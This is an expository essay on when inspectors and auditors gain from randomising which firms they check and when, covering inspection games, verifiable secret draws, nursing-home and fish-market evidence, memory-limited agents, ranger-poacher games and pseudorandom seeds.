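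Zollman replies that Ann values what Bob believes, not the randomness itself. She would prefer to use the assignment she thought best if she could convince Bob that it was random. The same applies to an audit body that wants to appear impartial. But if outsiders can verify the draw, the body can't easily fake it, so it has a strict reason to carry out a real one.

A random draw also has the advantage of being both impartial and hard to predict. If an agency visited firms in alphabetical order, nobody could accuse it of favouritism, but every firm could predict its turn. A senior official's secret choice might be as hard to predict as a random draw, but firms chosen repeatedly would have reason to complain.

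### Keeping the draw secret until after the visits

Brazil and Colorado can hold their draws in public because the mayors have already spent the money and the voters have already cast their ballots. If firms learned the results of a draw before the inspections, those selected might have time to correct violations, and the rest could break the rules safely.

An agency can avoid this by delaying disclosure. Before the draw, it chooses a long secret number and publishes a cryptographic hash of it, a code that anyone can calculate from the number but nobody can feasibly reverse. Members of the public then roll dice. A published formula combines the secret number, the dice rolls and each firm's registration number to decide which firms the agency will visit. Firms cannot calculate the list because they don't know the secret number. The agency cannot choose a number that spares a favoured firm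 because it has to commit to the number before it knows the dice rolls.

At the end of the quarter, the agency publishes the secret number. Anyone can check it against the hash, calculate the list and compare it with the visits. If each quarter's draw is independent, firms can't use the old list to predict the next one.

Delayed disclosure does not prevent leaks, because someone at the agency has to know the list before the visits. The agency can limit the damage by using a new secret number each week and telling auditors their destination only on the morning of the visit. The delay also lets an auditor skip checks for up to three months before outsiders notice, and firms that find out sooner can take advantage. An agency that has skipped visits might refuse to publish the number, so the penalty for withholding it should be at least as large as the penalty for skipping every check on the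 list.

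## When the timing of inspections should be random

An agency that draws a list of inspections for a whole quarter also has to decide when to make each visit. A firm can see whether an inspector has already come and can wait for a safer moment. In some models this gives the inspector a strict reason to choose the dates at random, while in others fixed dates are strictly better.

### One inspection and several periods

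In Dresher's arms-control game, the inspector has $m$ inspections to use over $n$ periods. The firm plans at most one violation and sees each inspection as it happens. The inspector scores +1 for a caught violation, −1 for an uncaught one and 0 if the firm complies throughout. The firm's score is the negative of the inspector's.

Suppose there are two periods and one inspection. If the inspector saves the inspection for period two, the firm knows a check is coming and complies. If the inspector uses it in period one, the firm can safely violate in period two.

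| | Firm waits | Firm violates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect now** | −1 | 1 |
| **Save the inspection** | 0 | −1 |

If the inspector inspects now with probability $p$, the inspector's average score is $-p$ if the firm waits and $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ if it violates now. These are equal at $p = 1/3$, so the inspector can guarantee an average score of $-1/3$. By the same method, the firm violates in period one with probability $1/3$. The inspector then catches a violation in $1/9$ of games and misses one in $4/9$. Half of the missed violations happen in period two, after the inspector has left.

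With three periods and one inspection, an inspector who saves the inspection while the firm waits enters the two-period game, which is worth −1/3. The other three scores stay the same. The two sides are now equal when

$$-p-\tfrac13(1-p)=2p-1,$$

which gives $p=1/4$ and an average score of −1/2. An inspector who reaches period two with the inspection unused follows the two-period solution and uses it there with probability 1/3. Seen from the start, the visit falls in period one with probability 1/4, in period two with probability 1/4 and in period three with probability 1/2.

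Von Stengel shows that this pattern is general. With one inspection and $n$ periods, the inspector is equally likely to visit in every period except the last, when a visit is twice as likely. Over 12 months, the chance is 1/13 for each month up to November and 2/13 for December. The chance is higher in December because a firm that waits until then already knows whether the inspector has come. An inspection in an earlier month can turn the inspector's loss of 1 into a gain of 1, whereas an inspection saved for December only turns a loss of 1 into 0.

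As in the one-period game, the inspector is indifferent in equilibrium about when to inspect. The random plan is better only because it guarantees an average score of −11/13, whatever the firm knows about the probabilities. An inspector who always goes in the same month scores −1 against a firm that works this out. With a single visit a year, the difference is small.

### When the inspections run out

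The firm's best moment comes when the inspector has no inspections left. In von Stengel's version of the game, the firm may plan up to $k$ violations, and the game ends when the inspector catches one. Let $v(n,m,k)$ be the inspector's average score with $n$ periods, $m$ inspections and $k$ planned violations remaining. If each successful violation is worth 1 to the firm and each caught one costs it $b$, the present period is this game:

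| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | $v(n-1,m-1,k)$ | $b$ |
| **Do not inspect** | $v(n-1,m,k)$ | $v(n-1,m,k-1)-1$ |

Von Stengel calls the game recursive because three of the four cells contain the value of a shorter game. The fourth cell, a caught violation, ends the game. One can therefore solve it by working backwards from the last period. When $m$ reaches 0, the firm violates in every remaining period until it has committed all $k$ violations. When there are at least as many inspections as periods, the firm always complies.

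The next table gives the solution for 12 months, one planned violation and $b=1$, which is Dresher's original scoring.

| Inspections available | Chance of an inspection in month one | Inspector's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.22 | −0.55 |
| 6 | 0.41 | −0.18 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 |

With six inspections for 12 months, the inspector inspects in the first month with a probability below one half, to keep some inspections for later. Every possible set of dates is equally likely only when $b=0$, which means that getting caught stops the violations but brings the firm no further penalty.

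Surprisingly, the inspector's probabilities in von Stengel's solution do not depend on how many violations the firm plans. With three periods and one inspection, a firm that plans two violations commits one in period one with probability 5/12, compared with 1/4 for a firm that plans only one. The inspector checks in period one with probability 1/4 in both cases. This is convenient because an inspector who skipped a period doesn't know whether the firm violated then. Von Stengel also lets the violations differ in value, as when a state steals nuclear material in several steps and the last step gives it enough for a bomb. The inspector can still ignore past violations, but only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the violator would have gained from it.

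Commitment helps the inspector here, as it does in the one-period game, but it offers no protection once the inspections have run out. Suppose that in the two-period game the inspector loses 0.5 when a violation is caught, instead of gaining 1. The inspector's average loss is then 2/3 without commitment and 1/3 with it. With commitment, the firm complies in period one, but in one game out of three the inspection takes place in that period, and the firm then violates in period two.

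Ferguson and Melolidakis connect the value of holding back an inspection with the chess maxim that a threat is stronger than its execution, but they also describe a game in which the maxim fails. A firm has 20 truckloads of toxic waste and 20 days to get rid of them. Each day it can dispose of a load legally at a cost of 1/2 or dump it in the river, which costs 1 if the inspector is watching and nothing otherwise. The inspector can watch on only one day, and should do so on the first day with probability 1/2. Any lower probability would make dumping the better choice that day, so if the inspector waited, the firm would certainly dump a load.

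An agency can avoid the problem by giving up the quota. If it visits each firm with probability 0.2 every month, independently of earlier visits, a firm visited in March faces the same risk in April. Von Stengel suggests that treaties could similarly specify an overall frequency and a public random device instead of a number of inspections. The disadvantage is that the number of visits varies. With a monthly probability of 0.2, about 7% of firms would have no visit in a given year, while others would have five or six. The agency's total workload varies much less if it supervises many firms.

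### Concentrating inspections on announced days

Independent draws at a constant rate deter firms only if the agency can sustain a high enough rate. The firm in the standard example complies if the chance of a check is above 0.2. An agency that can sustain a rate of only 0.1 and spreads its checks evenly deters nobody, and its expected utility is −19 a day.

The agency would do better to inspect on only half the days, at a rate just above 0.2, and to announce those days in advance. Firms then comply on those days and violate on the others, so the agency's average is about −10.2. If firms didn't know which days they were, they would put the chance of a check at 0.1 every day and would always violate.

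If the agency can sustain a rate of 0.3, the conclusion is the opposite. Spreading the checks evenly deters violations every day, because the expected loss from violating is 0.6, and an announced crackdown would only create days on which firms could violate safely. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, attribute a similar result to Edward Lazear, who concluded in 2006 that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise. They also cite a 2010 paper by Eeckhout, Persico and Todd on the same problem of getting the most compliance out of limited monitoring.

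Even when the agency announces the crackdown days, it must still randomise which firms it checks, because it checks only about one in five on those days and firms must not be able to foresee which. It could choose the days themselves in any way, such as every second week, since firms are told them in advance.

Real firms differ in how much they gain from violations, so they do not all start complying at the same inspection rate. If each extra check adds more compliance as checks become more frequent, concentrating the checks is better. If each extra check adds less (compliance is a concave function of the inspection rate), spreading them is better.

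### Punishment that may come soon or late

In the games so far, an inspection catches only violations happening at the time. Many real inspections also uncover past neglect, for example through maintenance records. A firm that has already neglected its work then has less reason to improve, because the next inspection will probably expose the past neglect anyway. Whether random dates are better in this case depends on how neglect affects the length of the firm's contract.

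In this example, two firms have contracts that pay them every year until the contract ends. Each firm gains 10 a year if it neglects the work. The first firm maintains a plant and gains 2 a year if it does the work. Neglect leads to an accident at a rate of 0.3 a year, and an accident ends the contract. The second firm does research and gains 8 a year if it does the work. Doing the work leads to a discovery at a rate of 0.3 a year, which also ends the contract. Both firms discount the future at 10% a year. An inspection always reveals past neglect, and the inspector then cancels the contract.

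Doing the work is worth 20 to either firm, since $2/0.1 = 8/(0.1+0.3) = 20$. Without inspections, neglect would be worth $10/(0.1+0.3)=25$ to the maintenance firm and $10/0.1=100$ to the research firm. The inspector commits to a timetable that makes neglect worth no more than 20. With inspections at fixed intervals of $T$ years, this requires

$$25\,(1-e^{-0.4T}) \le 20 \quad\text{for maintenance}, \qquad 100\,(1-e^{-0.1T}) \le 20 \quad\text{for research}.$$

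With random inspections at a constant rate of $\gamma$ a year, neglect is worth $10/(0.4+\gamma)$ to the maintenance firm and $10/(0.1+\gamma)$ to the research firm. For each kind of timetable, the table shows the one with the fewest inspections, discounted at 10% a year and counted only while the contract lasts.

| | Maintenance | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Longest fixed interval that deters neglect | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |
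| Average interval if inspections are random | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| Cost of fixed inspections | 2.02 | 0.69 |
| Cost of random inspections | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Random dates halve the cost of inspecting the maintenance firm but raise the cost of inspecting the research firm by 44%, because the firms differ in their attitude to risk over the date of punishment. A maintenance firm that neglects its work expects an accident before long, so it worries a great deal about an inspection next year and hardly at all about one in ten years. An inspection after four years lowers its expected utility by about 5, whereas a coin toss between one year and ten years would lower it by 8.6. The coin toss would also cost the inspector slightly less, 0.64 inspections instead of 0.67 after discounting.

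However, a single coin toss would not work as a timetable. If the first year passed without an inspection, the firm would know it was safe for the next nine. A constant rate of random inspection avoids this because the firm cannot use the time since the last visit to predict the next one. It is the only timetable that leaves the firm indifferent between work and neglect at every moment.

A research firm that neglects its work never makes the discovery that would end its contract, so it can expect to still be under contract at the next inspection. An inspection in four years therefore deters it almost as much as one next year. The inspector expects an honest firm to finish soon and would prefer to delay inspections, because many would then be unnecessary. A coin toss between inspecting after one year and after four would deter the firm slightly less than a fixed date after 2.2 years, and would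 cost more.

Let $\lambda_B$ be the rate at which neglect causes accidents and $\lambda_G$ the rate at which work produces success. Random dates are strictly better if $\lambda_B$ is larger, and fixed dates are at least as good as any others if $\lambda_G$ is larger. If the two rates are equal, the inspector is indifferent between fixed and random dates, even with full commitment. A firm that is more impatient than the inspector makes random dates more favourable, because its impatience has the same effect as a higher risk of accidents.

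These results change if inspections are unreliable. Suppose evidence of neglect at the plant appears only gradually, at a rate of 2 a year. A second inspection soon after the first is then nearly useless. Under the best timetable, the firm has no inspections for about a year after each one, may be inspected exactly at the end of that year, and after that faces inspection at a constant rate of about 13% a year. If evidence builds up slowly enough compared with the risk of accidents, fixed intervals are best even for maintenance.

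However, a firm that can remove the evidence of neglect in a few days, by putting its records and equipment in order, will do so just before a known inspection date. Random dates prevent this, so they are likely to be better for inspecting such firms.

### Inspections that keep the regulator informed

Regulators also inspect to find out what condition a firm is in. Varas and colleagues model a firm whose quality switches between high and low. Effort makes a switch to high quality more likely, and the firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. An inspection reveals the firm's current quality to everyone.

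If the regulator cares only about effort, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random, at a constant rate. With fixed dates, the firm has little reason to make an effort just after an inspection and more than enough reason just before one. The regulator would have to shorten every interval to strengthen the firm's incentive at the start. Random dates are strictly better here even though there are no accidents that could end the firm's contract early. In the maintenance and research examples, an inspection exposes any neglect since the last visit, whereas here the firm can make up for past neglect by improving quality before the inspector arrives.

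If the regulator cares mainly about information, fixed dates are best. A constant rate would waste some visits on firms inspected so recently that the regulator would learn little. When both aims matter, the best policy combines fixed dates with a constant rate. The regulator leaves each firm alone for a set time after an inspection. At the end of this "holiday" it inspects some firms and moves the rest to a list, from which it draws firms at a constant rate, regardless of how long they have been there.

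Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as a typical case for random inspections and aircraft maintenance as a case for fixed ones. US rules require some aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. Fixed checks suit aircraft because an airline has its own strong reasons to avoid a crash, and engine wear is more like an accidental fault than a planned violation. Random inspections were better for the maintenance firm above because its operator gained from neglect. A regulator that suspected an airline of skipping work would have more reason to make its visits unpredictable.

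### Unannounced but predictable inspections

Inspectors often arrive without notice but on a fairly regular cycle. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, studied nine US inspection programmes, including those for restaurants in New York, mines, public housing and drug factories. In each, the time since the last inspection was a good predictor of whether the next one was close. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, a study of food-safety inspections in Los Angeles County, explains that when compliance is costly, a firm that can anticipate inspections may comply only when it thinks one is likely.

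Gandhi and colleagues studied the effect in nursing homes. States must inspect each home without warning at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. In practice, 74% of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the last, and the chance of an inspection is close to zero until about week 35.

Most studies of inspections cannot observe firms between visits, but nursing homes report their daily staffing from payroll records. Gandhi and colleagues built an index of effort from staffing measures for 2017 to 2019 and the use of physical restraints and antipsychotic drugs, and tracked patients' survival from 2013 to 2019. Effort was higher for about 20 weeks after an inspection, when inspectors may return to check whether a home has corrected its faults. It then fell to a low level and rose again as the next inspection approached. Survival followed the same pattern, and an increase in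 effort of one standard deviation was associated with 5.4% fewer deaths.

Two checks support the view that homes were responding to the risk of inspection. Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles raised their effort earlier. Patients' expected survival, based on their health before admission, did not change over the cycle, so homes were probably not getting better results just by admitting healthier patients when an inspection was due.

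The graph of effort against inspection risk was concave, so spreading the risk is better than concentrating it. To estimate how much better, Gandhi and colleagues modelled how homes choose their effort and simulated different timetables with the same number of inspections.

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about quality |
|---|---|---|
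| Fixed date | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current cycle | 886 | 56.3% |
| Constant risk every week | 978 | 54.8% |

In the last column, 0% means that the regulator knows nothing about a home's present quality and 100% that it knows everything. Making inspections unpredictable would save 92 more lives a year, about as many as inspecting 10% more often would, but the regulator would know slightly less about present quality. The model of Varas and colleagues has the same trade-off, but in nursing homes little information is lost because quality changes quickly and a year-old inspection is a poor guide to it anyway.

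Nobody has tried the unpredictable timetable, so the figure of 92 comes from the model. Its 95% confidence interval, from 88 to 96, covers only the uncertainty in the estimated parameters, not the possibility that homes would respond to a constant risk differently than they do in the model. The simulations also assume that the timetable has no effect on effort during the first weeks after an inspection, when revisits are possible.

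A constant risk of inspection would also break the current rules, because with an average gap of 53 weeks, about 29% of gaps would last longer than the 15 months the law allows. A state could limit the gap by inspecting any home that reached 15 months, but homes nearing that limit would then know that an inspection was coming.

Extra inspections may also save more lives when their timing is unpredictable. In the simulations, inspecting 25% more often saves 226 more lives a year on the current cycle and about 247 if the timing is unpredictable. Gandhi and colleagues write that extra inspections are 50% more effective when they are unpredictable, but the difference between these totals is only about 9%.

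Random timing can't prevent a firm from improving its behaviour once the inspectors arrive. A nursing home inspection lasts about five days on average, and staffing jumps on the first day. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, find that homes respond to an inspection by bringing in more and better-qualified staff, admitting fewer patients and temporarily discharging others. Nearly all of these changes disappear as soon as the inspection ends. The resulting ratings still predict which homes are better, but they probably overstate how good the homes are. An inspector can avoid this problem by relying on records from before the visit, such as payroll data, which a home cannot easily change after the inspectors arrive.

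### Evidence on surprise as distinct from frequency

Gandhi and colleagues describe their study as the first to examine the predictability of inspections empirically, but *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) had already compared predictable and unpredictable visits to markets where vendors were illegally selling hake, a fish. Visits were also more frequent in some markets than in others. The researchers sent mystery shoppers to find out what the vendors were doing.

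Vendors could evade inspections by hiding the fish or freezing it. Hiding was about 3.5 times as common in markets with frequent, predictable visits as in any other group. Freezing was also more common under predictable visits, and it rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second, which suggests vendors were learning. Frequent visits gave them more chances to work out the schedule. An agency that inspects more often without varying its timing may help firms learn to evade inspections.

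This comparison separates surprise from frequency better than the nursing home study does, because inspectors actually used both kinds of schedule. But it covers small traders who could hide their goods in minutes. A nursing home needs weeks to recruit staff, and in Gandhi and colleagues' model, effort rises slowly before an inspection in large part because changing staffing levels quickly is costly. Surprise probably matters most when a firm can both break a rule and cover it up quickly.

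According to Gandhi and colleagues, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements of air quality to identify violations of the US Clean Air Act on days without official monitoring. Comparing monitored and unmonitored days can show whether polluters take advantage of a known calendar, but not whether a secret calendar with the same number of monitored days would be better. If the chance of monitoring on each day under the secret calendar were too low to deter polluters, they might violate the Act every day instead of only on unmonitored days, as in the example of the announced crackdown.

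Agencies can also improve compliance by targeting inspections better. Gandhi and colleagues cite several studies of such targeting, including one by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) on environmental inspections in India. An agency can target firms and still select them at random by giving riskier firms a higher probability of inspection. Suppose half the firms gain 10 from an unchecked violation, the other half gain 40, and all of them lose 40 if the inspector catches them. The inspection rate needed to deter a violation is $10/50=0.2$ for the first half and $40/80=0.5$ for the other. An agency that treats all firms alike has to inspect at a rate of 0.5 to deter everyone, while one that can tell the two groups apart needs an average rate of 0.35. It can publish both rates, as long as firms cannot predict the draws.

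## Limited memory and cleverer opponents as reasons to randomise

An agency that targets its inspections has to remember each firm's record and estimate what each firm could gain by breaking the rules. Real inspectors sometimes forget or misjudge these things, unlike most of those considered so far. Icard argues that such limits provide essentially the only two good reasons to randomise when the choice does not affect what the other side does. The first is that an agent who runs out of time to think should take the best option found so far, even if it involves tossing a coin. The second is that an agent with a finite memory can sometimes do strictly better by using a random device, even if working out the best plan takes no effort.

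Icard quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who claimed that for every random method there is a non-random one that gets better results from the same data but requires more thinking. The first reason for randomising, that the agent has run out of time to think, is consistent with this claim. The second reason contradicts it, because thinking harder about a plan doesn't help an agent who lacks the memory to carry it out.

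### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the standard example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. In Zollman's version, a professor driving home passes two identical barns and has to turn just after the second. Getting home directly is worth 3. If she turns after the first barn, she gets hopelessly lost, which is worth 0. If she misses both turns, she loses less time, which is worth 1. She is often distracted, so when she sees a barn she can't remember whether she has already passed one.

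She has two definite plans. Turning whenever she sees a barn is worth 0, and never turning is worth 1. If she instead turns with probability $t$ at each barn, she gets home with probability $(1-t)t$ and misses both turns with probability $(1-t)^2$, so the plan is worth

$$3t(1-t)+(1-t)^2 = 1+t-2t^2.$$

This is highest at $t = 1/4$, where it equals 9/8. Randomising is therefore strictly better than either definite plan.

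The averaging argument fails here because the driver draws twice, which puts $t^2$ in the formula. She gets home only if the two draws differ, and neither of her definite plans can make her go straight at one barn and turn at the next. A single coin toss at the office would not help, because she would then either always turn or never turn, and an average of 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. Kuhn's theorem does not cover a driver with such a poor memory.

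Ordinary forgetting does not give an inspector a strict reason to randomise. For example, she may know that this is her second visit but have forgotten what she found on the first. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from absentmindedness, which means being unable to tell whether one has been in the same situation before. Only absentmindedness makes expected utility depend on a power of a single probability. Without it, expected utility is linear in each probability when the others are fixed, so some definite action is always at least as good as randomising.

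Inspectors who all receive the same instruction can be in a similar position to the driver. Suppose five of them hear the same tip-off, one visit is enough, and they can't contact each other. If they are all told to go, all five turn up, and if they are all told to stay, nobody does. If each goes with probability 0.2, exactly one turns up about 41% of the time. Zollman discusses an argument of this kind by the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who wanted a rule that everyone in a community could follow when only some of them should act. An agency can solve the problem more easily by naming one inspector in advance.

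### Keeping to the plan on the road

The driver leaves the office intending to turn with probability 1/4, and then she sees a barn. Under her plan she always reaches the first barn and reaches the second three times out of four, so she puts the chance that this is the second at 3/7. Turning for certain is now worth $3 \times 3/7 = 9/7$. Zollman writes that this is more than the value of keeping to the plan, so she will abandon it.

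However, keeping to the plan is also worth 9/7 at this point. If this is the first barn, the plan is worth 9/8, as before. If it is the second, she has already avoided the worst mistake and the plan is worth 3/2. Weighted by 4/7 and 3/7, these average 9/7.

She seems to gain only if she changes what she does at both barns. If she still puts the chance that this is the second barn at 3/7, her best plan is to turn with probability 5/8, which appears to be worth 81/56, or about 1.45. But a driver who followed that plan would reach the second barn with probability only 3/8, so 3/7 would be too high. Judged from the office, the new plan is worth 27/32, which is less than never turning.

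In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry agree that the driver has different things to consider on the road than at the office, but deny that there is any paradox. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) cites their result that every plan optimal in advance is also optimal when it is time to act. Tewolde and colleagues test whether the driver would gain by departing from the plan once while expecting to follow it everywhere else. She would not, because turning, going straight and following the plan are all worth 9/7.

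The driver therefore has a strict reason to randomise when she chooses her plan, but at the barn she is indifferent, like the inspector in the mixed equilibrium. If an agency had this reason to randomise, it would write the random rule into its instructions, and its inspectors would gain nothing by breaking it. Under a binding announcement, by contrast, the inspectors would rather skip the check.

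### When memory is too small for the task

Icard shows that limited memory can matter in less contrived cases. Suppose a driver will pass 35 stop signs. A patrol officer is watching each one with probability 0.1, and a ticket costs 20. Stopping $K$ times costs $1.1^K$ in total, so each stop costs more than the last. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip any three, but the driver has to keep count to follow it. A driver who can't remember earlier signs has to treat them all alike.

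| Plan | Memory needed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop | None | 71.0 |
| Always stop | None | 28.1 |
| Skip each sign with probability 0.1 | None | 27.4 |
| Skip exactly three signs | A count | 27.1 |

Randomising gives this driver about 70% of what counting would gain over always stopping.

Another of his examples comes from work by Hellman and Cover in 1970 and 1971. A coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and both cases are equally likely. An agent sees repeated tosses and keeps guessing which coin it is, but can remember only its current guess. Without randomness, its best strategy is to guess 99% until the first tail and 90% from then on. Since even the 99% coin eventually lands tails, the agent has about a 68% chance of being right after 100 tosses and 57% after 200, and by 500 it does hardly better than chance.

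The best random machine also switches to 90% after a tail, but each time it then sees a head it returns to 99% with a probability of about 0.03. This makes it right about 77% of the time, however long the tosses continue. A single head is weak evidence for the 99% coin, so the machine should not switch back after just one. It doesn't have enough memory to count heads, but the small probability makes it wait for about 30 of them on average. No mixture of deterministic two-state machines could match it, because after 500 tosses every one of them is close to chance.

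According to Icard, limits on computing time do not seem to justify randomness in the same way, because most researchers now believe randomness does not enlarge the set of problems computers can feasibly solve.

Some animals seem to randomise when a fixed pattern is too long for them. Icard describes an experiment in which pigeons pecked a left or right key and earned more food the more evenly they produced all the short sequences of a given length. They learnt to repeat left-right or left-left-right-right when that was enough. When the best pattern was eight pecks long, almost all of them produced sequences that statistical tests could not distinguish from random ones. This fits the memory explanation, but the pigeons may have failed to discover the pattern, in which case Icard's first reason would apply.

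An audit body keeps records, so it has little need to randomise to make up for limited memory. Suppose careful suppliers make mistakes in 1% of deliveries and careless ones in 10%. An auditor whose only record of each supplier was the word "careful" or "careless" would have the same problem as the two-state machine. But an auditor who counted the mistakes in 100 deliveries, and classed a supplier as careless if there were four or more, would be right almost 99% of the time without randomising.

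Memory limits are more relevant to the data that auditors examine. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many different accounts appear in a log too large to store. Icard describes a method that assigns each account a random number between 0 and 1, the same one whenever the account appears, and stores only the smallest number so far. With 999 accounts, the smallest number averages 1/1000, so its reciprocal gives a rough estimate of the number of accounts. No deterministic method with so little memory estimates the number nearly as well for every possible log. This is a good reason to randomise the calculation, but not the choice of firms to inspect.

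Tewolde and colleagues also consider cases where the party being tested forgets. Testers who put AI systems in simulated environments assume that a system cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, which also requires it to forget whether it has been in one before.

### Opponents who think or learn faster

Even with perfect records, an inspector may face a firm that is better at predicting decisions. Zollman illustrates this with poker. Players have to bluff sometimes, and weaker players often feel that a stronger one always knows when they are bluffing. Early writers on poker theory recommended randomising for this reason. Randomising helps against an opponent who can only follow the player's reasoning, but not against one who can read the random result in the player's face.

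An opponent can also learn from experience. The professional player Annie Duke found that whenever she changed her style against Erik Seidel, who knew her play well, he adapted faster than she did. She stopped trying to outwit him, adopted a strategy that limited her maximum loss, and beat him. One win at poker is weak evidence, but her reasoning applies to anyone who meets the same opponent year after year. Some poker writers point out that there may be no need to randomise against an opponent who isn't trying to learn.

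The standard example shows how much an inspector can lose by being predictable. Suppose a firm's compliance manager can guess the inspector's deliberate decisions correctly with probability $a$, whether the decision is to check or not, but can't guess the result of a dice roll. The firm also knows the overall inspection rate $r$. When the manager predicts no check, the probability of a check is

$$\frac{r(1-a)}{r(1-a)+(1-r)a}.$$

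This has to be above 0.2 to deter a violation, which requires $r$ to be above $a/(4-3a)$.

| Chance that the manager guesses correctly | Inspection rate needed to deter | Inspector's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no better than guesswork) | Above 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | Above 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | Above 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | Above 0.69 | 1.38 |
| 1 | Always check | 2.00 |

Against a manager who guesses correctly 80% of the time, the inspector can use dice and check 20% of the time, or decide deliberately and check 50% of the time. An inspector who doesn't realise how predictable they are does much worse. If they decide deliberately and check 21% of the time, the firm violates whenever its manager predicts no check, and the inspector's expected loss is about 13.4.

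### Whether equilibrium play is safe

Duke's strategy limited her losses because poker is a zero-sum game. In such games, an equilibrium strategy is also a maximin strategy, meaning that no alternative has a better worst case. A player who uses it can expect at least the equilibrium payoff, even if the opponent knows the strategy. The inspector in Dresher's two-period game could guarantee an average score of −1/3 in this way.

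Zollman notes that this protection does not extend to other games. In the standard example, the inspector's equilibrium payoff of −3.33 is an average of −0.4 when the firm complies and −18 when it violates. The inspector isn't guaranteed this average, because the firm is indifferent between complying and violating. In a zero-sum game, an indifferent firm can't hurt the inspector by choosing one action over the other, because any loss to the inspector would be a gain to the firm.

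A maximin inspector always checks, as does a Γ-maximin inspector who knows nothing about the violation rate. This guarantees a payoff of at least −10, but it is more caution than ordinary firms require. A violation lowers the inspector's payoff from −2 to −10, while the firm loses 40. A saboteur might accept that loss, but a firm that cares about its own payoff would comply at a much lower inspection rate.

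The desire for safety therefore can't justify random checks in the standard example, but the risk that the firm will work out the inspection rate still can, for the same reason as under commitment.

### Rangers and poachers with limited memory

In *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, Liu and Halpern (2023) study players with limited memories who learn from each other. In each round, a ranger and a poacher each choose one of several sites. If they choose the same site, the poacher loses 1 and the ranger gains 1. Otherwise, the poacher's expected gain is the probability of a rhino at his site, and the ranger loses the same amount. Because the game is zero-sum and the ranger decides only where to go, an equilibrium mixture does protect her here.

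If the chances of finding a rhino at four sites are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the ranger in equilibrium visits them about 8%, 22%, 31% and 39% of the time, respectively. The poacher goes more often to the sites where a rhino is less likely, visiting the 0.2 site about 31% of the time and the 0.8 site about 20%. His equilibrium payoff is about 0.10 a round.

Liu and Halpern model the players as probabilistic finite automata, which are machines that have a fixed number of states and move between them in ways that can depend on chance. Each player remembers a limited number of the other's visits, treats the frequency of visits to each site as the other's strategy, and chooses the site with the highest expected utility. Once a player's memory is full, each new visit replaces a randomly chosen old one.

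In simulations of 1,000 rounds, players who could remember 1,000 visits came close to the equilibrium. A poacher who could remember only ten visits went to each site roughly in proportion to its number of rhinos. Most of the 94 people who played the poacher in an online experiment did the same. The simulated players randomise only to break ties between sites. Their other visits look random because their estimates keep changing. This is another way for mixed behaviour to arise without anyone choosing it.

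Learning made the ranger easier to exploit. When both players could remember 1,000 visits, the poacher averaged 0.098 a round, almost exactly his equilibrium payoff. His average rose to as much as 0.205 when he gave extra weight to the places where the ranger had caught him. The ranger tended to return to sites where she had recently found him, so he gained by leaving them sooner. If she had kept to her equilibrium probabilities, no strategy would have given him an expected payoff above about 0.10.

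Liu and Halpern also tested eight poacher strategies against several kinds of ranger. All eight did about equally well against rangers with fixed probabilities. Against rangers who learned, a poacher who remembered ten visits and gave extra weight to being caught did extremely well. The result for fixed probabilities was almost guaranteed, because those rangers used probabilities at or near the equilibrium, where all sites are equally good for the poacher. Badly chosen fixed probabilities would not protect the ranger in this way. For example, a ranger who visited all four sites equally often would let the poacher gain 0.35 a round at the best one.

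The learning ranger behaves much as Kadane and Larkey recommend, and a poacher who adapts to her learning can use it against her.

### Secret schedules instead of chance

An inspector who fears being predicted needs secrecy, but can get it without randomising. Some poker writers whom Zollman cites suggest basing decisions on many details of the game, such as how much money an opponent has or how long one has been at the table. An opponent who does not know which details matter can't learn the rule. Similarly, an official could choose next year's visits by hand and lock the list in a safe. Until somebody saw the list or found a pattern in the visits, firms would be as uncertain as if the official had used dice.

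But people are poor at producing random-looking sequences, so a firm might well find a pattern. A computer can do better by using a formula to stretch a short secret number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) examines when such a sequence can replace true randomness. In an equilibrium of a repeated zero-sum game that requires mixing, players with unlimited computing power need true randomness in proportion to the number of rounds. If one player has less, the other can exploit the shortage.

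The conclusion changes if the players' computing power is limited and one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography relies on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. If they do, a short seed can produce a sequence that no opponent with realistic resources can tell from a random one. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) had already found, in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, that players with limited computing power need far fewer random bits in that game.

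Hubáček and colleagues also find that in some non-zero-sum games, a fixed amount of randomness is enough however many rounds there are. This requires each player to have an equilibrium that gives them more than the lowest payoff the other side could hold them to. The standard example does not meet this condition, because the firm's equilibrium payoff is 0 and the inspector could hold it to 0.

An agency that decides every month whether to check each of 1,000 firms, with probability 0.2, needs about 0.72 bits of randomness per decision, or about 8,700 bits a year. If it generates these decisions from a 20-digit seed, the seed contains only about 66 bits. A firm with unlimited computing power could test every possible seed against the agency's past visits, and after about 100 decisions usually only the true seed would fit. A computer that tested a trillion seeds a second would need about three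 years to try every 20-digit seed, and $10^{20}$ times as long to try every 40-digit seed.

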